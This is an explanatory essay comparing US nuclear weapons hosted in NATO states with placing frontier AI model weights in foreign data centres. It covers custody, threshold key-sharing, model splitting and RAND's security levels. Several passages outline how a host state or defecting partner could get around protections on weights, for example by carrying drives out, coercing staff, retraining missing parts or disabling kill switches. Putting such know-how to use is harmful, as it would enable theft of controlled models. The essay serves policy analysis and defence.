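# NATO nuclear sharing and the risk that a host state seizes a copy of a frontier AI model

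## US nuclear weapons in allied countries, and copies of AI models abroad

Nuclear sharing is an arrangement in which a country without nuclear weapons hosts an ally's and trains to deliver them in war. The United States has had such arrangements with several members of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) since the 1950s. The first American warheads reached Europe in September 1954. About a hundred bombs remain there, in vaults at air bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey.

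A similar situation could arise with artificial intelligence (AI). The owner of a very capable AI model, whether a company, a state or a joint project of several states, might place complete copies of it in data centres in other countries. Each host government would then have a chance to seize the copy on its soil. The United States has faced the nuclear version of this problem for more than seventy years, so its experience is the obvious guide.

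### Sharing, stationing and custody

The host state is the state where a weapon is kept, and the owner is the party the weapon belongs to. Nuclear stationing means keeping weapons on a host's soil without giving the host's forces any part in their use. In nuclear sharing, the host's pilots train to drop the owner's bombs from their own specially equipped aircraft. In *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023*, a survey from the Federation of American Scientists, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2023) warn against the common belief that the owner hands over its weapons or the authority to launch them. Some allies had considerable control over American weapons during the Cold War, but they no longer do in peacetime.

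Custody means physical guardianship of a weapon, not the right or ability to use it. An American airman who guards a bomb in Belgium has custody but cannot arm it on his own. The Belgian pilot who trains to drop it has no custody in peacetime. Seizure means a host takes physical, legal or technical control against the owner's will. A host that overran a vault would gain custody the same day, but whether it could use the bomb would depend on the bomb's coded lock.

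"Dual-key" describes an arrangement in which two parties must both act before a weapon can be used. The keys were once physical. When the Royal Air Force operated American Thor missiles in eastern England between 1959 and 1963, a launch required a British officer's key to start the missile and an American officer's key to arm the warhead. Today's bombs have no such pair of keys, and the term now refers to a procedure. The United States must release the bomb and the host must supply an aircraft and crew, so either can stop the mission. The host can therefore veto the use of a bomb by its own pilots, but not the use of one carried by an American aircraft.

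### How NATO sharing works

The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 made NATO's discussions of nuclear weapons more urgent. That December the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, agreed to a stockpile plan from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, which became NATO's first formal nuclear arrangement. As Kristensen and colleagues describe it, the United States kept control and custody of the warheads, and only the president could order their use, though he could delegate that authority in war to NATO's Supreme Allied Commander. The warheads had to be kept apart from the missiles and aircraft meant to carry them until the United States released the warheads to NATO control.

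At least one American custodian stayed with the weapons at all times, including during transport and after crews had loaded them on aircraft, but the host was responsible for their security. A single American could therefore be all that prevented an ally's forces from taking a nuclear weapon they were guarding. In 1960 a joint committee of the US Congress found that the controls often existed more in theory than in practice, and that some allies could have launched weapons on their own, especially those on aircraft on quick-reaction alert. President Kennedy temporarily halted deployments to allies, and the committee's recommendations led to the permissive action link (PAL), a lock that prevents a weapon from being armed without the right code.

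Three layers of agreement between Washington and a host now govern the weapons:

| Agreement | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Atomic cooperation agreement | Which nuclear information the two governments may exchange |
| Atomic stockpile agreement | How weapons enter the country, and the terms for their storage, custody, security, safety and release |
| Service-level agreement | Detailed instructions, between the two countries' armed services, for carrying out the stockpile agreement |

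The service-level agreements are highly classified. Outsiders know little more than some codenames: Toolchest for the German agreement, Toy Chest for the Dutch, Pine Cone for the Belgian and Stone Ax for the Italian. Any written terms for what happens if a host government turns hostile or loses control of a base are presumably in these agreements, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how much the arrangement relies on rules and how much on trust.

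US nuclear bombs in allied countries are stored in vaults in the concrete floors of aircraft shelters. Each vault holds up to four bombs and has an elevator to raise them. At Kleine Brogel in Belgium, a US Air Force munitions support squadron guards and maintains the bombs, and the United States holds the codes. If the order came to use them, the squadron would pass custody to the Belgian air force, whose pilots would fly the mission.

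The US president makes the final decision to release the weapons, but it is less clear who would have a say beforehand. NATO owns no nuclear weapons and cannot launch any. Under guidelines that the allies accepted in Athens in 1962, the United States agreed to consult them before using nuclear weapons "if time permitted". Later procedures gave special weight to the views of the countries most directly affected, including those whose territory or aircraft the mission would use. According to a 2022 NATO factsheet, a mission can go ahead only with approval from the Nuclear Planning Group, which includes every NATO member except France, and authorisation from the US president and the British prime minister. Kristensen and colleagues doubt that consultation on this scale would take place in an actual conflict, and find it unclear why a British prime minister would need to authorise the release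 of American bombs.

### Numbers and hosts

The US deployment in Europe peaked in 1971 at more than 7,000 nuclear weapons, spread across Belgium, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey, the United Kingdom and West Germany. From 1991 the United States withdrew all its ground-launched and naval tactical weapons from the continent, leaving about 700 bombs. That number fell to 480 by 2000 and to 180 by about 2007.

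The current weapon is the B61-12, a bomb with a guided tail kit, which finished replacing older versions in Europe in 2024. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, the annual survey they write for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimate that 100–120 of them were in Europe in January 2026. All such figures are outside estimates. The most detailed breakdown by base is the one that Kristensen and colleagues gave in 2023, when the older bombs were still in place:

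| Base | Host state | Estimated bombs, 2023 | Whose aircraft would carry them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleine Brogel | Belgium | 10–15 | Belgium's |
| Volkel | Netherlands | 10–15 | The Netherlands' |
| Büchel | Germany | 10–15 | Germany's |
| Ghedi | Italy | 10–15 | Italy's |
| Aviano | Italy | 20–30 | The United States' |
| Incirlik | Turkey | 20–30 | The United States', flown in during a crisis |

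On these figures, about half of the bombs were at Aviano and Incirlik, where American crews would fly the mission. This arrangement is closer to stationing than to sharing, although Turkey keeps some aircraft in a reserve role. Incirlik's safety came into question during the 2016 coup attempt. Turkey does not let the United States base bomber aircraft there permanently, so in a crisis the United States would have to fly crews in to collect the bombs or ship the bombs elsewhere first.

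The list of participants may grow. The United States kept nuclear weapons in Britain from 1954 until about 2007, and by 2023 there were signs that the US Air Force was preparing its base at Lakenheath to store them again. In 2025 the British government announced that it would buy 12 nuclear-capable F-35A aircraft to join the sharing arrangement. Kristensen and Korda expect the Royal Air Force to have a nuclear role again with these aircraft from the early 2030s, for the first time since 1998.

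### A treaty drafted around the arrangement

American bombs were in seven European countries before the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 existed, and they stayed after the hosts had joined it, although the treaty might seem to rule this out. In Article I, the nuclear-armed parties promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. In Article II, the other parties promise not to receive either.

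In the early 1960s, the NATO allies debated "hardware" solutions, which would have given them a share in nuclear forces, and "software" solutions such as consultation, planning and training. The Soviet Union worried mainly about West Germany. Through 1965 and 1966, American and Soviet negotiators exchanged letters and statements to find out what the other side could accept. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the Soviets made clear in 1966 that they did not object to the software solutions, and the Americans assured them that the United States would never give up its veto over the launch of its own weapons. The two governments then wrote Articles I and II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty together, so that the text left NATO's existing arrangements alone and denied West Germany any control of nuclear weapons.

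The remaining difficulty was wartime, when an American squadron would hand a bomb to a German or Dutch pilot. In 1967 the US government told its allies that its arrangements involved no transfer of weapons or control unless and until there was a decision to go to war, at which point the Non-Proliferation Treaty would no longer be controlling. The legal case for sharing therefore depends on Americans keeping custody of the bombs in peacetime, so that no transfer takes place. Russia accepted this for decades but has more recently repeatedly accused the United States and its allies of violating Articles I and II of the treaty. In March 2023 President Putin nevertheless cited the American practice as a precedent when he announced that Russia would place nuclear weapons in Belarus, and he maintained that doing so would break no obligation.

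No comparable treaty governs who may hold a copy of an AI model. A host's duties to a foreign owner would have to come from contracts, ordinary law and any agreements the governments concerned chose to sign.

### What a copy of a model is

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model does its work well. The research institute RAND describes them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities, and it calls a model "frontier" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its time. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model without further help from the company that trained it.

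A model's file size is the number of weights multiplied by the storage each one takes, commonly one or two bytes. The leading companies mostly keep the size of their models secret, but the largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released for anyone to download in 2024, has 405 billion weights, or about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. A model with a trillion weights would need one or two terabytes. Either model would fit on a drive small enough to carry in one hand.

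Running the model takes much more equipment than storing it. The processors read the weights again for every token (a word or a piece of one) they produce, so the weights have to be in very fast memory right beside them. A recent AI chip has roughly 80 to 300 gigabytes of this memory. A one-terabyte model therefore needs perhaps four to fifteen chips, plus some more to keep track of users' conversations. A company with millions of customers needs many thousands of chips, but most of them repeat the work of that small group. A government that seized a model for its own officials and researchers could therefore manage with a small part of a commercial data centre.

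A data centre that serves a model normally holds all of it, because the model's layers work in sequence and the chips in a group pass results to one another many times for each token. If half of the layers were in another country, every token would have to wait for signals to travel there and back. Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, but that fraction changes from token to token, so the data centre still needs all the weights. *The classified frontier* (2026), from the technology newsletter *Exponential View*, points out that customers send text and get text back, but the weights never leave the servers.

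A hosted copy is a complete set of a model's weights in a data centre outside the owner's territory. Serving a model from a data centre abroad normally creates one, but selling access to customers abroad from domestic servers does not.

### The delivery to Los Alamos

One transfer of frontier model weights into another institution's building is on public record, though it took place within the United States. In January 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that it would work with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, where American scientists design and maintain nuclear weapons. Joshua Keating, who visited the laboratory a year later for Vox, reports in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) that an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed guards, brought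 the weights of the model o3 to the site in locked metal briefcases in May 2025.

Only the reporter describes the briefcases, but Los Alamos and OpenAI have both confirmed the installation. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that Venado was running o3 on a classified network, for work that included studying how plutonium ages. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) confirms that the company's reasoning models are on the machine, as a shared resource for Los Alamos and two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

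Venado has 2,560 of the combined processors that would run o3, each with roughly a hundred gigabytes of fast memory. OpenAI has not published o3's size, but if it were a terabyte, about a dozen of those processors could hold it, and Venado could run about two hundred copies at once. OpenAI would need to deliver the weights only once, because Venado's operators could copy the file within the machine without the company's help.

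OpenAI seems to have given up custody of the weights, in the sense used in nuclear sharing. The weights went onto a government machine inside the laboratory's fence, on a network closed to the outside world. Neither institution mentioned in its announcement a lock on the weights or OpenAI staff posted to guard them, as American airmen guard the bombs at Kleine Brogel, though such safeguards may exist. OpenAI also had little reason to fear its host, which answers to the government of the company's own country. If the weights had gone to a laboratory in another country, they would have been a hosted copy, and the safeguards would have mattered much more.

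### The question and three answers to it

The record of American nuclear weapons abroad may help show whether the owner of a frontier AI model can place copies in other countries without giving a host government the chance to seize and use one. Few writers have compared the two cases directly, so much of the argument relies on inference from work on one or the other. Supporters of joint international AI projects have reason to spread the copies among several states and divide the keys, so that no single government can run the model or deny it to the others. Those who doubt that technical locks would hold would keep the models at home, because a host controls the building, the power supply and the police, and has time to work on breaking the locks on anything it seizes. Others would drop the comparison altogether, because a stolen model, unlike a stolen bomb, can be copied any number of times.

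## The case for spreading copies and keys among several states

Advocates of joint projects that spread a frontier model among several states tend to accept some risk that a host will seize a copy, because they see a greater danger that the leading state will break the agreement and keep the model for itself. A country that built the most capable AI alone could dominate every other country, and its leader could use the same AI against the country's own citizens.

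### MacAskill's plan for nine founders

The philosopher William MacAskill sets out the most concrete plan of this kind in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He proposes that a coalition of democracies build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The coalition would have a temporary monopoly, so it could slow down at dangerous moments without losing a race, and no single country would control the result. MacAskill argues that a coalition is less likely than one democracy to become a dictatorship, because each member would fear the others and insist on checks. Few democratic leaders want to rule as autocrats, so the median leader of a group is also less likely to want to than one picked at random.

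The nine founding members would be the "Five Eyes" countries, which already share intelligence (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and four countries essential to the supply of advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The United States would have 52% of the votes, because MacAskill doubts that it would join with a smaller share. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the American government could usually decide alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

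Half of the project's computing would be on American soil and the rest in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches, mechanisms that let an authorised party disable a data centre or its chips. The project would also encrypt the weights and divide the means of unlocking them, so that unlocking would require two-thirds of the founders. MacAskill adds the caveat "if technically feasible" to this last measure. Both measures are meant to guard against American defection, for instance if the United States took full control of the data centres once the project had created AGI.

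MacAskill modelled the plan on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the United States had the technology and money to build the system alone, but in 1964 founded a joint venture with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% on top of the American share, so the Americans had to win some European support. New agreements in 1973 capped the American share at 40%.

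The United States has therefore accepted limits on its control of a strategic technology in which it led. Those limits applied only to its votes, and an American company, COMSAT, managed the satellite system for its first fifteen years. MacAskill's proposal goes further, because it would give eight other governments the means to disable American data centres. He calls his note work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong. Since first writing it, he has also become more hesitant about whether an international project is desirable at all.

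### What middle powers hope to gain

Other advocates would build a joint project without the United States. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) is written for what it calls bridge powers, countries with real strengths in AI but too few resources to reach the frontier alone. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues estimate in it that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. A bridge power that relies on American or Chinese models depends on a foreign state that could copy its data, degrade the service or cut it off. If it avoids those models, it falls behind in productivity, science and military strength.

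Europe experienced this dependence in 2026. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey's *Access is Not Safety* describes how the AI company Anthropic gave NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency access in early June to Claude Mythos 5, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Ten days later the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, then lifted the order on 1 July. Congress may add to such powers. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January that would let the department license foreigners' remote use of American computing technology, according to The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026).

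A copy hosted in Europe and run by Europeans could have kept working through those weeks, at least physically. An order from Washington would not have switched it off, which would have made it useful to its hosts but might also make its owner hesitate to send it.

Abecassis and colleagues want a partnership with a "semi-distributed structure", in which researchers work together at a few core sites and members contribute computing from elsewhere. They would use as few computers as possible in non-member countries or under foreign ownership, partly because whoever runs a data centre can exploit physical access to it. Every host would then own part of the model and have less reason to seize a copy, though it may still want full ownership.

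Training across borders has recently become more practical. Developers used to need all their chips at one site because the chips had to exchange results constantly. In newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then the sites average their changes and start again from the result. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) finds that training this way would ease Europe's shortage of large power connections and make political agreement easier, since more countries could have a data centre. It would not add any chips. At the start of 2026, Europe had the equivalent of about 123,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, against roughly 1.4 million in the United States. On current plans, Europe will have about 3.2 million in 2030 and the United States at least 19.4 million. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey add that nobody has yet shown the newest methods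 to work at the scale of the largest models.

When several sites train a model together, each usually has a complete working copy of the weights, so a project that trained in nine countries would give nine governments a copy they could seize. The members would divide control only if they also found a way to divide the model or its key.

Some supporters of an allied project would keep it in one country. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading companies, with the computers in the United States and American agencies in charge of security. The American government would probably make the decisions after notifying or consulting its allies, who could object or withdraw but would have no lock of their own on the model. Belfield accepts this partly because a project with many decision-makers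 risks gridlock and more members would give spies more opportunities.

### How several governments can share a key

Threshold encryption divides a key among several parties so that a set number of them must cooperate to unlock the data. The project would first encrypt the weights with an ordinary key, which is a random number of up to 78 digits. A terabyte of encrypted weights is useless without the key, so the governments need to divide only the key.

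MacAskill suggests a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general determining a curve takes one more point than its highest power. The secret is the height of the curve at zero, and each party receives one other point on it.

Suppose the secret is 7, and any three of five parties should be able to recover it. The steps are as follows:

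1. Choose two random numbers, say 3 and 2, and use them with the secret to form the curve *f(x)* = 7 + 3*x* + 2*x*².
2. Give each party the value at its own position. The five shares are *f*(1) = 12, *f*(2) = 21, *f*(3) = 34, *f*(4) = 51 and *f*(5) = 72.
3. To recover the secret, three parties find the one parabola that passes through their points and read off its height at zero. For the first three parties the algebra reduces to 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34, which is 7.

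The first two parties cannot do this alone, because a different parabola fits their two points for each possible secret. If the third share were 34, the secret would be 7, but if it were 36, the secret would be 9. In this toy version they can work out that the secret is odd, because all the numbers are whole. Real systems avoid this leak by keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large prime number, so any group below the threshold learns nothing about the secret, however much computing power it has.

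For nine founders and a threshold of six, the curve's equation would have five random numbers and a highest power of *x*⁵. Any six founders could unlock the weights, and any four could prevent this by refusing to take part, because only five would be left. The United States could not unlock the weights alone or stop six other founders from doing so. Of the 84 possible groups of six founders, 28 exclude it.

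The key would therefore distribute power very differently from the votes. The United States would have 52% of the votes but only one of the nine key shares, the same as New Zealand. The Five Eyes countries together would be one share short of unlocking the model, while the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany together would have exactly enough shares to prevent that.

If one party creates the key and hands out the shares, it can keep the key, so the founders would have to generate it jointly. If they later combine the shares on one machine, whoever controls that machine learns the key. Stricter versions avoid this by having each party do part of the decryption with its own share, so the whole key never exists in one place. The model still needs readable weights while it runs, which gives a host another opportunity to take them.

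Other designs divide control of the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one in which the owner encrypts a model so that only certain chips, each with its own private key, can decrypt and run it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a tamper-proof security processor for AI chips, with rules that anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could set. Belfield also discusses chips that would start a large training run only after every party had approved it, which he likens to "distributing a veto". This would let any one member block a run, whereas the nine-founder plan requires four to block.

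### Nine copies compared with nine shares

Giving nine governments a full copy each is very different from giving each a share of a key, because with full copies a single defection is enough to lose control of the model. Suppose each host independently has a 1% chance of defecting in any year. The chance that one host stays loyal for ten years is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%. The chance that all nine do is 0.99⁹⁰, or about 40%, so there is about a 60% chance that at least one defects.

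With key shares, six of the nine founders would have to defect before they could use the model without the rest. Each founder has about a 9.6% chance of defecting during the decade, so the chance that at least six do is about 1 in 20,000.

| Arrangement | Defections needed | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| One full copy in one host state | 1 of 1 | About 10% |
| Full copies in nine host states | 1 of 9 | About 60% |
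| Nine key shares: unlock the model | 6 of 9 | About 0.005% (1 in 20,000) |
| Nine key shares: block the model | 4 of 9 | About 0.7% (1 in 140) |

These numbers are only illustrative. The 1% does not come from the history of nuclear hosts, and a real government's temptation would grow as the models improved. The assumption that governments defect independently matters more, because a war, a collapse of the alliance or a sudden advance in AI could push many of them to defect together. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance over the decade of a crisis that made six founders defect at once would alone be twenty times the figure in the table. The lock also protects only against groups of fewer than six, since the rules let any six founders unlock the model against the wishes of the other three.

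The table also shows a drawback of sharing keys, which is that four unhappy governments could deny the model to everyone. This is about 140 times as likely as six taking it. A country with its own full, working copy can keep using the model whatever the others do. A middle power that mainly fears being cut off would therefore want a full copy, while someone who mainly fears that one government will act alone would want to share the key. MacAskill seems to intend an encrypted copy in each country with a shared key, which would give the hosts less independence than full copies but make seizure much less useful.

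### NATO's abandoned Multilateral Force

In the early 1960s the United States tried to create a nuclear force that no single ally could use or take. *The Multilateral Force debates* (Kustnetsov, 2004) traces the idea to December 1960, when Secretary of State Christian Herter offered NATO five submarines with eighty Polaris missiles if the Europeans could agree on how to manage them. Under President Kennedy it became a plan for surface ships. *Details Of Nuclear Force Proposals* (1963), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, described about 200 missiles, probably on redesigned cargo ships, under international ownership.

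The plan divided both custody of the missiles and the power to fire them. Sailors from several countries would serve together on each ship, so one country's crew members could not take it without overpowering the others. A committee could fire the missiles only by unanimous vote, much like a threshold encryption scheme that requires every key share to decrypt.

The mixed crews seemed to work. From 1964 the American destroyer *Biddle* sailed with a crew that was half American and half from Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Turkey, Italy and Greece. According to Kustnetsov, the sailors cooperated well during exercises and port visits that lasted until December 1965.

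The governments had more trouble cooperating. The Americans mainly wanted to reassure West Germany and keep it from seeking its own nuclear weapons, since the force would have left the United States with 95% of NATO's nuclear weapons. Britain thought the force expensive and more likely to encourage German interest than to satisfy it. France turned firmly against the plan in late 1964 and threatened to leave NATO and disrupt the Common Market if West Germany took part. The Soviet campaign for what became the Non-Proliferation Treaty damaged the plan further. Even the Germans, its keenest supporters, worried that other Europeans could veto the use of nuclear weapons on German soil.

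The United States would not give up its veto either. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 322* (1964), President Johnson told officials to stop pressing allies for a binding agreement and insisted that any charter require American consent to fire. He would reconsider only if the major European nations achieved full political unity, with a central authority able to decide on nuclear use. Neither the force nor a British alternative won approval in 1965. According to the US State Department's official history, the allies set up the Nuclear Planning Group in December 1966, which gave them a forum for discussion instead of shared weapons.

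American law was also an obstacle. The US State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* describes a meeting at which Kennedy learned that the plan would require changes to the law on custody of warheads. Officials thought the allies would find the force more attractive if the United States, like the other members, exercised control only at the top. If the United States had kept its own guards beside every missile, it would have had physical control that no ally could match.

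MacAskill's plan would require a larger concession than Johnson was willing to make. Six founders could unlock the weights over American objections, whereas no member of the Multilateral Force could have fired a missile without Washington's consent. The American government might still agree if it badly needed its allies' money, talent and chips. MacAskill thinks it could need them that badly if it expected AGI soon. But the obstacles in the 1960s were mostly political, and better encryption would not have removed them.

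A shared lock may also be less practical for a model than for the missiles, which could deter an attack without being fired. A model is useful only when it runs, so if six governments had to approve every installation, the project would have a strong incentive to get approval once and then leave the model unlocked.

### Whether the United States could ignore the locks

An American government with 52% of the votes and half of the computers might not need to break the agreement openly. MacAskill's draft treaty lists the decisions that count as major, including deployment, the release of weights and amendments to the treaty itself. The list omits how the encryption is designed, which hardware is used and how the kill switches are managed. On a plain reading, the United States could settle all of these by simple majority, and so choose who builds the safeguards for its own data centres.

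The draft treaty also weakens the rule for major decisions. MacAskill's main text requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, but the treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes. Companies may buy some of the project's shares but cannot vote them. If companies bought all of the 23% on offer to outsiders, and those votes dropped out of the count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5%, which is just enough to make even the major decisions alone. The drafters of a real treaty could fix both problems by requiring two-thirds of the founders as well as two-thirds of the votes, and by putting any change to the locks on the list.

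The computers are a harder problem. MacAskill expects the project to hire companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, all American or American-owned. Whoever trains a model has its weights before anyone encrypts them. Once a model was running in the United States, the government there could try to copy the weights from the machines and disconnect the kill switches. A small group of the chips could keep a copy running.

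If any founder could use a kill switch alone, then on the earlier assumptions there would be a 60% chance that, within ten years, at least one defector could shut the project down. MacAskill concedes that the United States might never accept kill switches, and offers a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. This would discourage the United States from defecting, but if it did defect, it would still have its own chips and probably a working model.

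Engineers might avoid some of these problems by dividing the model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) uses the term "shared model governance" for arrangements in which a model can train or run only if all parties agree. Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, proposed giving each party a different part of the weights. They measured how much training someone with only some of the parts would need to recover the model's original performance. In tests on image recognition and video games, the difficulty of recovery depended less on how many weights were missing than on their type and place in the network. They concluded that splitting might be feasible in some settings where training is very expensive. But a state with half of a project's computers would be unusually well placed to retrain the missing part.

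*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a newer defence in which each participant runs one part of a model, and the system keeps changing the weights in each part while the model as a whole works as before. A participant who moved from part to part and saved each one would end up with parts from different moments, which do not fit together. But the security argument assumes that any attacker, or group of attackers, has far less computing power than the project needs. That assumption would fail if one member supplied half of the machines.

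The allies' best protection may be their ability to withhold chip supplies afterwards. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese and South Korean firms are also important to the supply chain. Belfield thinks this gives the allies some leverage to be included in an American project, although he doubts that those in East Asia could defy a country they rely on for defence. MacAskill adds that they could threaten to supply China instead. The locks would help because the United States would have to break them, which would probably alert its partners. However, cutting off new chips would have little effect for months, because the United States would still have those it had already installed.

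A secret break would be worse. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a state that finds a way around the shared rules on its chips and then withholds its signature from any change to them. The others would remain bound by rules that it had escaped. Any state could block changes this way if every signature were required, and the United States could do so if its signature were always required. With a threshold of six out of nine, the other eight founders could change the rules without the defector if they discovered the break in time.

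## The case against placing frontier models on foreign soil

The surest way to stop a foreign government from seizing a model is to keep every copy out of reach of its police, courts and army. Supporters of this approach argue that each new host adds another government that could change its mind, and that the owner may not recover from even one seizure, because the host could copy the weights within hours.

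Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied this argument to the Gulf states in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), when American companies were considering building very large data centres there. He warned that a Gulf government might steal the weights and pass them to China, or seize the data centres once the race to build AGI intensified. He argued that even an unspoken threat to do so would give it power over the United States. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar argument in a memo to staff that WIRED reported in July 2025. He defended accepting investment from the Gulf but opposed building large training clusters there, because he thought it too dangerous to hand AI's supply chain to authoritarian governments.

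Aschenbrenner objects mainly to dictatorships as hosts and would accept close democratic allies, so his argument would not rule out Belgium or the Netherlands. The case against hosting in any foreign country depends more on how hard it is to protect model weights from a determined state.

### Why every extra copy matters

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government for a 2024 study of how attackers could steal model weights. The study lists 38 methods, from stolen passwords to military takeover. One is to look for a copy that is less well guarded than the main one, such as a backup or a file that a researcher forgot to delete. RAND therefore recommends keeping all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems, and many of the other defences it proposes depend on this.

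Even if an owner guarded a hosted copy as carefully as the one at home, the foreign site would need its own guards, technicians, network connections and suppliers, and an attacker could target the weakest site.

Anyone who stole a model would also avoid the cost of training it. RAND cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. To run the stolen weights, a thief would need only computers and the model's architecture, the design of the network that the weights fit into. A remote hacker would have to find both elsewhere, but a host that took over a working data centre would have the computers and the architecture, which is in the software running on them.

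Each added host raises the risk that a foreign government seizes a copy of the model. Keeping every copy at home would remove that risk, though spies and hackers could still steal the weights.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND grades security by the strongest attackers that a system could probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
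|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Guarded data centres, no weights on personal devices |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Software that makes the weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
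| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated storage, eight independent layers |

At SL5, the owner would keep all weights that were not serving users on a network with no outside connection. Nobody could enter the room unsupervised, and even approved staff could not take large amounts of data out of it. The owner would make its own software and hardware or buy them from extremely reliable suppliers. It would also add noise and delays to the machines' activity so that an eavesdropper could not learn secrets from their power use or radio emissions.

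RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. A model that serves customers is especially hard to protect because it can't be kept offline, and RAND recommended developing special hardware to protect such models. Its experts disagreed widely about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

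The protections that leading developers described in 2025 fell well short of SL5. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May, it adopted a security standard aimed at criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. The standard did not cover states that specifically target the company, as a host trying to seize a model would. Google DeepMind's February 2025 safety framework, which used RAND's scale, recommended roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. These recommendations did not show how secure Google's existing models were.

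### Why a host is harder to stop than a hacker

RAND's analysis mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights secretly. It warns that companies will find it significantly harder to protect them in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power on their own soil. A host has several advantages over a hacker on another continent.

A host state can bypass some of the best defences against remote theft. If the owner limits data leaving the building to 63 kilobytes a second, a hacker would need about six months to extract a one-terabyte model, which would give the owner time to notice. A government that controls the building could avoid this limit by carrying the drives out or running the model on site. Only encryption or some other lock on the model itself might still prevent this.

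The host also has power over the people who work there. It can arrest employees, cancel their work permits or legally require them to cooperate, whereas a foreign spy has to trick, bribe or blackmail them, often from a distance. RAND notes that governments may also require suppliers to weaken their products, or secretly agree with them to do so.

A model's owner can normally expect the police to help if someone breaks in at home, but a foreign host might send its police to seize the model, and private guards are unlikely to fight them. RAND thinks SL5 would require help from national security agencies, which is also harder to arrange abroad. American agencies would have to vet staff and look for spies under the host's laws, or rely on the host's agencies to do it.

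A host that seized a model would find it much harder to hide what it had done than a hacker, who might never be identified. RAND points out that a military takeover of a data centre would have severe consequences and probably provoke serious retaliation. A government that depends on the United States for its defence or its chips would have a lot to lose. Aschenbrenner's warning therefore depends on the model becoming so valuable that a host would accept the punishment.

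Location also matters less for the most capable states, which might be able to steal the weights from American soil. It matters most for a country without a first-rate intelligence service, because hosting a copy would give its government a chance to take the weights that it could not otherwise get.

### American rules on weights and chips abroad

The US government accepted part of this case in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, already controlled advanced chips. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended the controls to model weights, on the grounds that advanced models could help hostile users develop weapons of mass destruction, attack computer networks and carry out mass surveillance. The framework's aim, as quoted by the law firm King & Spalding,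 was for the most advanced American weights to be stored abroad "only under stringent security conditions".

The framework required a licence to send covered weights to any country. It applied only to models whose developers keep the weights private, and it exempted any model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best openly published one. Companies based in the United States or 18 partner countries could move weights among those countries without applying for a licence. The partners included four of the five countries that host American nuclear bombs (Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands) but not the fifth, Turkey.

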